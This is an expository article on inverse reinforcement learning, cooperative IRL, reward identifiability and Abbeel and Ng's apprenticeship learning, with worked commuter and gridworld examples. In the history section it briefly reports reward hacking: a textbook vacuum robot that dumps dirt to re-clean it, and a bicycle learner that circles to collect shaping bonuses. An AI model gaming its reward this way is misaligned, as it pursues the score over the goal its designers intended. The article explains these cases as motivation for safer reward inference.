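# Inverse reinforcement learning from expert demonstrations, and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

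## Rewards, policies and demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that studies how to infer someone's goals from their behavior. The input is usually a set of expert demonstrations, which are records of the situations a skilled person faced and the actions they took. The output is usually a reward function, which assigns a score to each situation or action. Control engineers, economists and psychologists have their own versions of the problem. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a variant introduced in 2016, treats the problem as a game between a person and a machine in which only the person knows the objective.

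Driving is the standard example of a task where inferring a reward from demonstrations is useful. Most adults can learn to drive well, but hardly any could write down how many seconds of delay are worth avoiding one hard braking, or how much room to give a cyclist when a queue is building up behind. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses driving because people are familiar with the considerations but struggle to state the exact trade-off between them. Parr (2024), in the lecture slides *Learning From Observing Behavior*, makes the same point with cycling, since few riders could name the quantity they optimise while staying upright. For other tasks, the reward is easy to state. In chess, a win can score 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, so there is no need to infer the reward from grandmasters' play. Parr also doubts that inferring a reward makes much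 sense in finance, where costs and gains are already measured in money.

### A commute as a decision problem

Almost all of this work models sequential choice as a Markov decision process (MDP). For example, a commuter driving home waits at a junction and can take the highway or a country lane. The *states* are the junction, a traffic jam, the lane and home, and the *actions* are the two roads. *Transition probabilities* give the chance of reaching each next state. The highway leads straight home with probability 0.75 and into a jam with probability 0.25, while the lane is slow but its outcome is certain. From the jam or the lane, the next step is home. The process is "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on the present state and action.

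The *reward function* assigns a score to each state. Suppose that arriving home scores 10, being in the jam −8, being in the lane −1 and being at the junction 0. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, reduces rewards that come later. With γ at 0.9, a reward one step away is multiplied by 0.9 and a reward two steps away by 0.81.

A *policy* is a rule that fixes which action to take, or with what probability, in each state. Its *value* is the discounted total of reward it can expect to collect. Always taking the lane is worth 0.9 × (−1) + 0.81 × 10 = 7.2. A clear run on the highway is worth 9 and a jammed one only 0.9, so the highway averages 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 0.9, or just under 7. The lane wins narrowly. In larger problems nobody can compare whole journeys by hand, and the standard tool is the equation that Richard Bellman published in the 1950s, which defines the best achievable value of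 a state in terms of the states that can follow it:

V(s) = r(s) + γ maxₐ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Here r(s) is the reward in state s, p(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to s′ after action a, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The value of taking a particular action and then behaving optimally is usually written Q. At the junction, Q is 7.2 for the lane and 6.975 for the highway.

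Reinforcement learning takes the scores as given and finds the policy that collects the most reward, typically by trial and error when the transition probabilities are unknown. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the scores from observed behaviour. In the commuter example, an observer sees the commuter take the lane and knows how often the highway jams. Suppose the observer also knows every score except the one for the jam. The lane is then the better road exactly when the jam scores below −7, so the commuter's choice rules out a mild dislike of jams but not any stronger one, whether the score is −7.1 or −700. If the other scores are unknown too, far more reward functions fit, including one that scores everything zero and makes all behaviour equally good.

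### What to take from a demonstration

People who collect demonstrations may want rather different things from them. The simplest is a copy of the actions. *Behaviour cloning* is supervised learning of a policy from recorded pairs of state and action: the engineer picks a model such as a neural network, measures how far its predicted actions are from the expert's, and adjusts it until the gap is small. No reward function comes into it. Nor does any assumption that the expert was acting well, as Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out in their survey of the economics and machine-learning literatures. A clone of a bad driver is a success by this standard. (Cloning has a practical weakness too, since small errors can carry the copy into states that the recordings do not cover.)

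Another aim is only to match the expert's performance. Suppose a second lane, just as slow and just as reliable, runs beside the first. A machine that always took the second lane would be a poor copy of the commuter, disagreeing at every junction, but it would collect the same 7.2. Abbeel and Ng pursued this aim, which they called apprenticeship learning. Their algorithm guesses a reward function and uses it to find a policy. They proved that this policy performs close to the expert's level, measured by the expert's unknown reward, but noted that the algorithm may never recover that reward.

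The most demanding aim is to find out what the expert wants. The commuter who takes the lane may hate jams, or may hardly mind them and like the view from the lane. A machine that got this wrong could still drive the commuter home by the right road every evening, so neither its agreement with the commuter nor its score would reveal the mistake. The mistake would show only if something changed and the two motives led to different choices.

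Research papers often don't distinguish between these aims, partly because the same algorithms serve more than one of them. Good performance on the demonstrated task is evidence that a method has achieved the second aim, but only weak evidence that it has achieved the third. The third aim is the one that matters if a machine is to act on someone's behalf in situations that nobody demonstrated.

### When the surroundings change

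The main argument for inferring a driver's reward instead of copying the driver's actions is that a policy depends on both what the driver wants and what the roads are like. If the roads change, the policy is out of date. The driver may well want the same things as before, though, and a machine that has inferred the reward can use it to work out a new policy.

Suppose widening the highway cuts the chance of a jam from 0.25 to 0.10. The table gives the value of each road for a commuter who hates jams (jam −8, lane −1) and for one who enjoys the lane (jam −2, lane +2).

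| Commuter | Chance of a jam | Highway | Lane | Better road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hates jams | 0.25 | 6.98 | 7.20 | Lane |
| Hates jams | 0.10 | 8.19 | 7.20 | Highway |
| Enjoys the lane | 0.25 | 8.33 | 9.90 | Lane |
| Enjoys the lane | 0.10 | 8.73 | 9.90 | Lane |

Both commuters behave identically before the roadworks, and a policy cloned from either would keep taking the lane indefinitely. The roadworks make that a mistake for the commuter who hates jams. A machine with the right reward function for that commuter would switch to the highway, but one that had wrongly inferred a love of scenery would stay in the lane. A reward function therefore carries over to new conditions only if the inference has separated tastes from circumstances, and the original behaviour may not contain enough information to do that.

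In the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) describe a robot that must cross a city quickly after watching an expert's routes. If the robot only copies the expert's actions, it learns to turn right at a certain intersection but not what to do at one the expert never visited. If it instead infers a preference for higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, it can plan a route through streets that appear in none of the recordings. They add that the learner's body may differ from the expert's, so the expert's best policy may not be the learner's best even on the same streets.

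The idea has experimental support, at least in simulation. Rawat and Rust describe work from 2018 by Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine on a simulated four-legged "ant". The researchers disabled two of its legs after training. An ant trained by an imitation method whose learned signal depended on the original body failed completely, but one with a reward function designed to be separable from the body's dynamics could develop a new crawling gait. However, the theorem behind that separation applies only to deterministic environments and rewards that depend on the state alone. Rawat and Rust warn that a car whose designers fail to separate preferences from dynamics may drive well in the city where the data was collected and badly on rural roads. A correct reward also doesn't help a machine that has a poor model of its new surroundings, because the machine still has to work out what its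 actions will do.

### Where the problem came from

The inverse problem predates the field called reinforcement learning. In *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, a RAND Corporation memorandum, Bellman and Kalaba (1963) started from an optimal policy and the constraints on a system and looked for the criterion that would produce that policy. They found it in some simple cases. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) gave a full analysis for systems with linear, unchanging dynamics, a single control variable and a quadratic loss. He set out to find *all* the performance measures for which a given control law is optimal, so his problem allowed for more than one answer from the start. Engineers still call this line of work inverse optimal control.

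Economists have worked on the problem since the 1980s, when John Rust and others built on Daniel McFadden's earlier models of one-off decisions to estimate the preferences behind sequences of decisions. They call this structural estimation, as opposed to "reduced-form" work, which summarises behaviour without explaining it. Rawat and Rust compare this distinction to the one between IRL and plain imitation. Economists, too, want to know preferences so that they can predict behaviour when conditions change. Denmark, for example, has long taxed new cars heavily and has seldom varied the tax, so past data alone could hardly show what a lower rate would do. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danish car owners' preferences under the existing tax and used them to compute the market equilibrium under other taxes. They found that combining a lower tax on new cars with a higher tax on petrol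 could leave most citizens better off, raise revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

In machine learning, the usual starting point is *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998), a three-page extended abstract by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell that cites papers on foraging bees, birdsong and the gaits of horses alongside Rust's economics. Two years later, Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined the task as "extracting a reward function given observed, optimal behavior" and offered the first algorithms for it under that name. Their scientific motive was that, if reinforcement learning is a fair model of how animals and people learn, researchers need to find out what reward the animal or person is pursuing. They also wanted to give artificial agents reward functions that would make them behave well in some domain.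 Cognitive scientists have since taken up the scientific motive by modelling how people infer each other's goals as a kind of planning in reverse.

Concern about AI safety was another motive for inverse reinforcement learning. A machine given the wrong objective will still pursue it, and a more competent machine will pursue it more effectively. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) borrows an example from Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, in which a vacuum robot that earns reward for each act of cleaning up dirt does best by dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again, indefinitely. If people cannot reliably write down the correct objective, a machine that infers it from their behaviour looks safer. But the machine will usually have to act before it has finished inferring the objective, so it needs a way to represent its uncertainty.

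### Beliefs about a hidden reward

The representation that most of this literature uses is a *belief*, a probability distribution over the candidate reward functions. It is convenient to let a set of numbers θ, the *reward parameters*, stand for whichever reward function is the true one. Bayes' rule then tells the observer how to revise the belief after seeing an action a:

P(θ | a) ∝ P(a | θ) × P(θ)

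Each candidate's new probability is its old probability multiplied by how likely the action was under that candidate, rescaled so that the new probabilities add up to one.

A driverless car now serves the commuter on the original roads, where the highway is jammed one time in four. The car starts by giving equal probability to two possibilities. Either the commuter hates jams (−8) and prefers the lane, or minds them only a little (−2) and prefers the highway. The lane scores −1 in both cases. The car also assumes that people take the road they prefer nine times in ten. If it sees the commuter drive home by the lane once, the probability that the commuter hates jams rises from 0.5 to 0.9. A second trip by the lane raises it to nearly 0.99, and a trip by the highway after that lowers it to 0.9 again. If the car had assumed that people always take the road they prefer, it would have been certain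 after the first trip and could not have explained the third.

Ramachandran and Amir introduced Bayesian inference to the field in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007). They combined prior knowledge with evidence from the expert's actions to get a distribution over reward functions, whereas earlier methods had picked a single one.

When part of the state is hidden from the decision-maker, the MDP becomes a *partially observable* MDP, or POMDP. A robot that cannot see round a corner faces one, and so does a doctor who cannot see the disease directly. Russell, in *Uncertain Learning Agents*, suggests that partial observability is perhaps the main reason intelligent agents need memory, since what they can see at the moment is not enough to act on. In the standard treatment, the agent plans as though its belief about the hidden part were itself part of the state, and it expects that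 belief to change as observations come in.

For the driverless car, the hidden part of the state is the commuter's taste. If the commuter is equally likely to hate jams or not, the highway has an average reward of 7.65 and the lane 7.2, so the car should take the highway. After the car observes one trip by the lane, the highway's average drops to 7.11, and the car should take the lane instead. The lane becomes the better choice once the probability that the commuter hates jams exceeds five in six. If the car could ask before setting off and got an honest answer, it would always choose the right road and average about 7.76. At even odds, asking is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the commuter's reward by less than about 0.11. The same calculation gives the value of asking and the value of driving, so the car needs no separate instruction to ask questions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also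 put θ in the hidden part of the state, and they let the person take the machine's belief into account when choosing actions.

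## Which reward functions fit an observed behaviour

The example gave the driverless car only two candidate rewards to weigh, but an observer who starts from a commuter's behaviour alone has to work out which of all possible reward functions would make that behaviour optimal. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* identifies those functions exactly for problems with finitely many states.

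### Ng and Russell's condition

Suppose the reward depends only on the state. Action labels are arbitrary, so we can call the expert's choice a₁ in every state, even if a₁ means "turn left" in one state and "brake" in another. Let R be the column vector of rewards, with one entry per state. Let Pₐ be the matrix of transition probabilities for action a, whose row for state s gives the chance of landing in each state next.

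Someone who follows the expert's policy forever collects the present reward plus the discounted value of wherever a₁ leads, so V = R + γPₐ₁V. Solving for V gives

V = (I − γPₐ₁)⁻¹ R

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse equals I + γPₐ₁ + γ²Pₐ₁² + …, and each entry is a discounted count of how often a person who starts in one state and follows the expert can expect to be in another. Multiplying by R turns those counts into values.

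The expert's policy is optimal exactly when nobody can gain by taking some other action once and then going back to it. The present state pays the same whatever the action, so only the value of the next state matters, and the requirement is PₐₗV ≥ PₐV with l = 1. Substituting for V gives the condition:

(Pₐ₁ − Pₐ)(I − γPₐ₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 for every other action a

The bracket on the left is the difference between the next-state probabilities under a₁ and under a. The inequality must hold in every row, with one row for each state.

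Many rewards satisfy the condition. Any constant reward c does, including R = 0, because every state then has value c/(1 − γ) and each row of both transition tables sums to one, which makes the difference zero. The inequalities are also linear in R, so adding two solutions gives another. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, Choi and Kim (2011) give a version of the condition for rewards that also depend on the action, and it too has infinitely many solutions.

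### Three states and a gamble

In a world with three states, A, B and C, an agent can move from any state to any other or stay put. The expert always goes to B and stays there. With three states and two alternatives to the expert's action in each, the condition produces six inequalities, but these reduce to the requirement that B's reward be at least as high as A's and at least as high as C's. We cannot tell from the expert's behaviour how A compares with C, or how far either falls short of B.

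Two rewards for (A, B, C) therefore fit: a mild reward of (0, 1, 0.9) and a harsh reward of (0, 1, −100). In this world, a machine will behave the same whichever one it infers, going to B and staying there.

If the direct road from A to B is closed, someone in A can either stay, which is worth 0 a step, or take a gamble that ends permanently in B or C with equal probability. The gamble is worth 0.95 a step under the mild reward and −49.5 under the harsh one. A machine that had inferred the mild reward when the harsh one was true would take the gamble, even though it had agreed with the expert in every state of the original world. More recordings of the expert going to B would not have prevented this. If the direct road had stayed open, the machine would have gone to B rather than gamble under either reward.

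Ng and Russell knew that their condition left too many candidates and proposed a rule for picking one. It chooses R to maximise

Σₛ minₐ (Pₐ₁(s) − Pₐ(s))(I − γPₐ₁)⁻¹ R − λ Σₛ |R(s)|

where Pₐ(s) is the row for state s and the minimum runs over the actions other than a₁. R must satisfy the condition above, and no entry may exceed a fixed size. The first term is the margin by which the expert's action beats the next best one, added up over the states. Without the limit on size, multiplying every reward by ten would always improve the margin. The second term, weighted by λ, favours rewards that are zero in most states. This is a linear programme, a type of problem that computers solve efficiently even when it is large. Choi and Kim had more success adding up the margins over all the alternatives, because the smallest margin may be a poor guide when several policies are optimal.

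In the three-state world, with rewards limited to between −1 and 1, the original rule returns (−1, 1, −1) if λ is below 1.5 and (0, 1, 0) if it is between 1.5 and 3. Above 3, the penalty makes every reward zero. Both non-zero answers give A and C the same reward, so a machine using either would accept the gamble. The tie comes from the rule's preference for clear margins and simple rewards, which Ng and Russell presented as a heuristic. Nothing in the expert's behaviour supports the tie. Later methods use a model of how experts make errors to choose among the candidates by probability.

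### Changes that leave the best policy alone

Some of the ambiguity is harmless in any environment. For example, multiplying all rewards by a positive number changes the units but not the decisions. A less obvious case comes from reward shaping, the practice of adding bonuses to guide a reinforcement learner.

Carelessly chosen bonuses can change which policy is best. Klassen (2016), in slides presenting the main paper on the subject, gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 at each step and earns 100 at its goal. If the designer adds 3 for every step towards the goal, the bicycle earns more by riding in a circle than by reaching it. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm encountered this problem in 1998. They rewarded a learner for driving a bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The learner circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

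Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids the problem. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds to every move from s to s′ the bonus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a long journey, the bonuses cancel. The first contributes γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), the next γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on, until only −Φ(s₀) is left, which depends only on where the journey starts. From a given start, every policy's value therefore shifts by the same amount, and the ranking of policies doesn't change. The argument doesn't use the transition probabilities, so it still holds if the roads change, provided the discount factor stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, apart from rescaling the reward, any other kind of bonus may make the learner's policy suboptimal unless one assumes more about the problem.

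An observer therefore doesn't need to distinguish a reward from a shaped version of it in order to plan. But the mild and harsh rewards rank the gamble differently, so no combination of rescaling and shaping can turn one into the other.

### What each kind of data can settle

Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on the data and on how the reward will be used. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) give a test for this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. The data are good enough for an application if rewards that would produce the same data always give the same answer in that application. The table lists some of their results for unlimited data.

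| Data | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in each state | Anything that leaves those optimal actions the same |
| Action probabilities of a noisily rational expert | Shaping, and shifts of reward between possible next states |
| Noisy comparisons of any two stretches of behaviour | Rewards for impossible moves |
| Noisy comparisons of whole runs from the start | Shaping with equal potential at every starting state, and rewards for unreachable moves |
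| Error-free comparisons of any two stretches of behaviour | Scale, rewards for impossible moves and, in some MDPs, the relative sizes of rewards |

Noisy comparisons identify more about the reward function than error-free ones. In the model Skalse and colleagues use, people make more mistakes when two options are close in value, so the error rate indicates the size of the difference, while error-free comparisons give only the order. This advantage depends heavily on the noise having exactly the assumed form, which real human error may not have.

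Demonstrations do well by this test for planning in the same world, because the optimal actions determine everything about the reward that a planner there needs to know. They may not be enough for planning in a changed world. Suppose a machine observes a commuter who hates jams and infers the correct reward, except that it adds 9 to any highway drive that runs into a jam and subtracts 3 from any clear one. With a jam one time in four, the two errors cancel, since 0.25 × 9 = 0.75 × 3, and the machine takes the lane, as the commuter does. After the widening, with a jam only one time in ten, the errors lower the highway's value by 1.8 to 6.39. This is below the lane's 7.20, so the machine keeps taking the lane when the commuter would switch to the highway.

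Skalse and colleagues proved that for any true reward, another reward can be chosen that fits all the data from the old environment but gives an action any average score in the new one, wherever that action's transition probabilities have changed. The two rewards can therefore disagree by any amount. The proof requires that rewards can depend on the next state. If they can depend only on the current state and action, this freedom disappears, but others remain, as the mild and harsh rewards show.

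Combining types of data helps when each type can rule out reward functions that the others can't. Within a single environment, however, most types leave similar ambiguities about the reward, so Skalse and colleagues suggest collecting data from several environments instead.

### Watching the expert in more than one world

The gamble is a good way to tell the mild reward from the harsh one. We can set A's score to 0 and B's to 1, since this only fixes the zero point and the units. An expert in A who accepts an even gamble between B and C must score C at −1 or higher, and one who refuses must score it at −1 or lower. If the chance of B is p, the threshold is −p/(1 − p). An expert with the harsh reward would accept only if the chance of B were better than 100 in 101. By varying the odds, an observer can estimate any negative score as precisely as needed, but each choice by a perfectly rational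 expert gives only one inequality.

An expert whose choices are slightly random reveals more, because the frequencies carry information about size. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed an expert who maximises reward plus a bonus for unpredictability. Such an expert takes every action sometimes and better actions more often, to a degree set by the rationality parameter β, which the observer knows. They proved that if the expert takes action a in state s with probability π(a | s), then for any numbers v(s) at all, the reward

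r(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

reproduces those probabilities exactly, and v(s) is the value of each state under it. The behaviour determines the logarithm and leaves one free number per state. The three-state world has nine pairs of state and action, for example. An observer learns six independent probabilities, since the three in each state must sum to one, and three numbers remain free.

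The terms in v are a shaping bonus averaged over the states an action might lead to. The bonus cancels out under the transition probabilities used to compute the averages, but it stops cancelling if those probabilities change, because the averages are then out of date.

A second environment is useful because of that same failure to cancel. If the expert has the same reward there, the formula must hold for the new action probabilities too. Subtracting one version of the formula from the other eliminates the reward. In the three-state case, this leaves nine equations for six unknown values. Cao and colleagues proved that two environments fix the reward up to an added constant, provided they differ enough for these equations to have essentially one solution. They add that the solution may be of little practical use if the equations are nearly redundant, because small errors in the estimated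 probabilities then become large errors in the reward.

Changing the discount factor can have the same effect. An action's value combines its immediate reward with the value of the states it leads to, and an expert who cares less about the future gives those later states less weight. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) showed in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* when two experts who differ only in discount factor are enough. The transition probabilities must meet the same condition that would let a single expert reveal a reward that depends only on the state. With people, the harder part may be finding two who want exactly the same thing and whose discount factors differ by a known amount.

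Rolland and colleagues also proved that an expert's behaviour does not reveal how much the expert values variables that the expert cannot influence. For example, a commuter may love sunshine, but this does not affect their choice of road because no road makes the sun shine. Observing the commuter on different road networks would not reveal the preference either. This matters only when a machine makes a decision that affects how much sunshine the commuter gets, such as booking their holiday.

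### Choosing which worlds to watch

These theorems assume a fixed set of environments. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), the learner chooses which of the available environments the expert should demonstrate in next. A robotics lab might vary the environment by changing an object's mass or friction, which is easier than getting more of a skilled operator's time.

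Villin and colleagues' algorithm first takes demonstrations from a set of environments in turn until it has a rough estimate of the reward. It then calculates how much the best policy in each environment depends on parts of the reward that are still uncertain, and selects the environment where that dependence is greatest for the next demonstration. They proved that, after this warm-up, the worst loss of reward across the set shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, however many environments the set contains. In an environment outside the set, a further loss can remain because of parts of the reward that no environment in the set reveals, and more demonstrations don't reduce it.

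The guarantee rests on strong assumptions. The reward must be a weighted sum of known features, the expert must be optimal apart from noise of known strength, and the states and actions must be few enough to list. If the assumed noise is wrong, it adds an error proportional to how far the expert falls short of optimal.

One experiment used random problems with 20 states and ten training environments that varied unevenly. After 100 demonstrations, the worst loss over 1,000 new environments was 0.126 when the algorithm actively chose environments from the start and 0.196 when it took them in turn. With demonstrations from only one environment, IRL had a loss of 0.244 and behaviour cloning 0.200. When the training environments varied evenly, cloning again beat single-environment IRL, with a loss of 0.151 against 0.182, and active choice barely improved on taking turns. These results fit poorly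 with the usual argument that rewards transfer better than copied actions, since a reward inferred in one environment transferred worse than a copy in these tests. Only methods that saw several environments did clearly better.

The gain was larger in mazes. With 100 layouts available, choosing layouts actively took 20 demonstrations to match the result of using them in turn for 100. The active method often picked mazes where walls cut off every goal. An expert in such a maze wanders at random, which shows that all the squares it can reach are worth the same. In both experiments, the version without a warm-up did best, although the proof covers only the version with one.

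### Keeping the whole set

Another approach is to keep the whole set of rewards that fit the behaviour, which researchers call the feasible reward set, and add constraints as evidence arrives. The set shows what the observer doesn't know, but it is hard to use for choosing actions. For example, a machine in A that prepared for the worst reward in the set would always refuse the gamble, and would give up 0.95 a step whenever the mild reward was true.

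An imperfect demonstrator can rule out reward functions that a perfect one cannot. Suppose a novice in the three-state world spends half the time in B and half in C, and someone who can judge the results confirms that the novice averages at most 0.1 less reward per step than the best policy. With R(B) = 1, the novice's average reward is (1 + R(C))/2, which must be at least 0.9. R(C) must therefore be at least 0.8, which rules out the harsh reward. The expert's demonstrations could not rule it out, because the expert never visits C.

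*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) builds a method on this idea for cases where nobody performs optimally. Each demonstrator has a declared upper limit on how far their performance falls short of optimal. The method keeps only the reward functions under which every demonstrator stays within their limit. Adding a demonstrator never enlarges this set, and is certain to shrink it if they visit enough new state-action pairs and their declared limit is small enough.

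Kim and colleagues proved two guarantees about how close the set comes to containing only rewards that make the truly optimal policy optimal. One applies when some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally. The other holds even if they all perform poorly, as long as every badly wrong reward would violate at least one demonstrator's limit. Both guarantees cover only the environment where the demonstrations took place, so the rewards in the set may disagree in a new one.

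The method was tested on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, using demonstrators who each knew how to use just one portal. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the optimal policy's shortfall under the inferred reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With a maximum-entropy method, which fits a probability model to the pooled demonstrations, the shortfall fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because most of the demonstrations at any portal showed someone failing to use it. In a second test, a small language model was trained to score answers to arithmetic problems, with five demonstrators who could each use one of five calculation tools. The learned score ranked the correct answer above a nearly correct one 70% of the time on average, against 32% for the maximum-entropy method. Rating every answer the same would give 50%.

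The method's main requirement is the list of limits. Saying that someone falls short by at most 0.1 is a claim about the unknown reward, so whoever makes it must be able to judge performance even though they cannot write the reward down. This is plausible for a driving examiner, but less plausible for a task that nobody has assessed before. When no limits are available, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking the results on held-out data.

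## Performing as well as the expert without recovering the reward

An engineer who only needs a machine to perform as well as the expert in the same environment doesn't have to identify the true reward among the many that fit the demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship learning instead matches the expert on a short list of totals.

### Feature expectations

Abbeel and Ng assume that the designer can list what the expert might care about, even if nobody can say how much each item matters. Each item is a *feature*, a number between 0 and 1 that describes the current state, such as whether the car is in a jam. Let φ(s) be the list of k feature values in state s. The reward is a weighted sum, R(s) = w·φ(s), in which only the weights w are unknown.

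Because the weights are the same at every step, they can be taken outside the formula for a policy's value:

V(π) = E[Σ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ)] = w·E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ)] = w·μ(π)

The vector μ(π) holds the policy's *feature expectations*, the expected discounted total of each feature under the policy. The commuter's three features are being in the jam, being in the lane and arriving home. Taking the lane has feature expectations (0, 0.9, 0.81). Taking the highway, if it jams one time in four, has (0.225, 0, 0.8775). Multiplying each entry by its feature's score (−8, −1 and 10) and adding the results gives the same values as before, 7.2 for the lane and 6.975 for the highway.

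An observer can estimate the expert's feature expectations, μ_E, by averaging over recorded runs, without knowing any weights. Suppose the observer then finds a policy π whose feature expectations lie within a distance ε of μ_E. If w* is the true set of weights,

|w*·μ(π) − w*·μ_E| ≤ ‖w*‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

The left-hand side is the difference in value between the machine and the expert. The first step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the dot product of two vectors is never more than the product of their lengths. The second step uses the convention that the sizes of the weights add up to at most 1, so the length of w* is also at most 1. This convention only fixes the units of reward. The argument holds for any weights that satisfy it, so the machine can match the expert's value without knowing the true weights.

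### Two versions of the algorithm

To find such a policy, Abbeel and Ng alternate between guessing a reward and solving for the best policy under it. Their *max-margin* version works as follows:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is ε or less.
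4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the list and go back to step 2.

When the loop stops, no choice of weights lets the expert beat every policy on the list by more than ε. At least one policy is therefore nearly as good as the expert under the true weights, but which one depends on those weights. The designer can inspect the policies and pick one, or the machine can mix them by drawing one at random at the start of each run, with the odds set so that the average feature expectations come as close as possible to the expert's. *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) cites a theorem showing that any such mixture can be replaced by a single policy that randomises at each step and has the same feature expectations.

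The *projection* version replaces step 2 with a little geometry. It keeps one running point, μ̄, which holds the feature expectations of the current mixture. After each new policy, with feature expectations μ, it moves μ̄ along the straight line towards μ and stops at the point nearest the expert:

μ̄ ← μ̄ + [(μ − μ̄)·(μ_E − μ̄) / (μ − μ̄)·(μ − μ̄)] (μ − μ̄)

The remaining gap, μ_E − μ̄, becomes the next set of weights.

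Suppose there are two features, and the expert's values are (6, 3) while the first policy's are (2, 5). The gap is (4, −2), so the first guess at the reward gives the first feature a positive weight and the second a negative one. Suppose the best policy under that reward has values (8, 1), which is more of the first feature and less of the second than the expert has. The line from (2, 5) to (8, 1) has direction (6, −4), and the fraction in the formula is (6 × 4 + 4 × 2)/(6² + 4²) = 32/52, or about 0.62. The projected point is therefore about (5.69, 2.54). A machine can reach it by using the second policy 62% of the time and the first policy 38% of the time. This reduces the distance to the expert from 4.47 to 0.55.

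The new weights are about (0.31, 0.46). The second feature had a negative weight in the first guess, but its weight is now larger than the first feature's. The expert's preferences have not changed. The weights only point from the current mixture towards the expert, so they change whenever the mixture does.

Each round makes progress because the new policy is the best one available under the current weights. It must do at least as well as the expert under them, so its feature expectations lie level with the expert's or beyond them in the direction of the gap, and the line towards them passes closer to the expert. Abbeel and Ng proved that both versions stop after at most

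O( k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) × log( k / ((1 − γ)ε) ) )

rounds. The number of states doesn't appear in the bound, although it affects the cost of each round, which involves solving a whole reinforcement learning problem. The bound is also very loose. For 64 features and a discount factor of 0.99, the formula in the proof allows more than eight million rounds to get within 1% of the largest possible total reward, while Abbeel and Ng's own plot of convergence on a problem of that size covers 30.

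Zahavy and colleagues showed that the projection version is an instance of a general optimisation method that Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published in 1956. They could then use a known improvement to that method, which takes weight away from early policies that no longer help the mixture. With this change, the number of rounds grows only with log(1/ε). Making ε ten times smaller adds a fixed number of rounds, whereas the original bound grows at least a hundredfold.

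### The gridworld and the highway

Abbeel and Ng first tested the method on a grid of 128 by 128 squares, divided into 64 regions of 16 by 16. Each region had its own feature, and about one in ten had a reward. Each move had a 30% chance of failing and sending the agent in a random direction. The learner saw recorded runs by an expert who followed the best policy.

They compared apprenticeship learning with three simpler imitators. One copied the expert's action in any square the expert had visited in the recorded runs and moved at random elsewhere. The other two used a single rule for each region, either reproducing the expert's mix of actions there or always taking the most common one. Apprenticeship learning came close to the expert's performance after a few runs, far fewer than the others needed. The two region-based imitators never reached the expert's level, because the best action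 can vary within a region. The test suited apprenticeship learning, though, because the reward was a weighted sum of the 64 features and the learner was given the transition probabilities, which none of the imitators used.

The second test was a driving simulator in which the learner's car moved along a three-lane highway faster than all other traffic. It could steer into any lane or drive off the road on either side. Fifteen features recorded the car's position across the road and its distance from the nearest car in its lane. One of the researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, some deliberately dangerous. The algorithm ran for 30 rounds per style, and the researchers picked a policy by inspection. The table gives the share of time spent in collision and the weight on collisions in the reward that produced the chosen policy.

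| Style | Expert's collisions | Learner's collisions | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids collisions, prefers the right lane | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.077 |
| Hits as many cars as possible | 0.117 | 0.133 | 0.234 |
| Right lane, leaves the road to avoid cars | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.106 |
| Off the road on the right, returns to hit cars | 0.060 | 0.057 | 0.108 |
| Middle lane, ignores other cars | 0.060 | 0.054 | 0.009 |

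The learner reproduced every style recognisably. The last two drivers collided equally often, one on purpose and the other through indifference, and the weights reflect this difference. That is encouraging, but Abbeel and Ng stress that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights. They also could not measure the learner's performance in reward, because nobody had specified a reward for any of the styles.

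### Copying a bad driver

The inequality limits how much better or worse than the expert the machine can do. Syed and Schapire write in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* that the apprentice will do almost as well as the expert but "also almost as badly". In their driving simulator, the projection algorithm learned to copy a bad expert exactly, driving slowly, hitting other cars 2.23 times a second and leaving the road 8 times a second.

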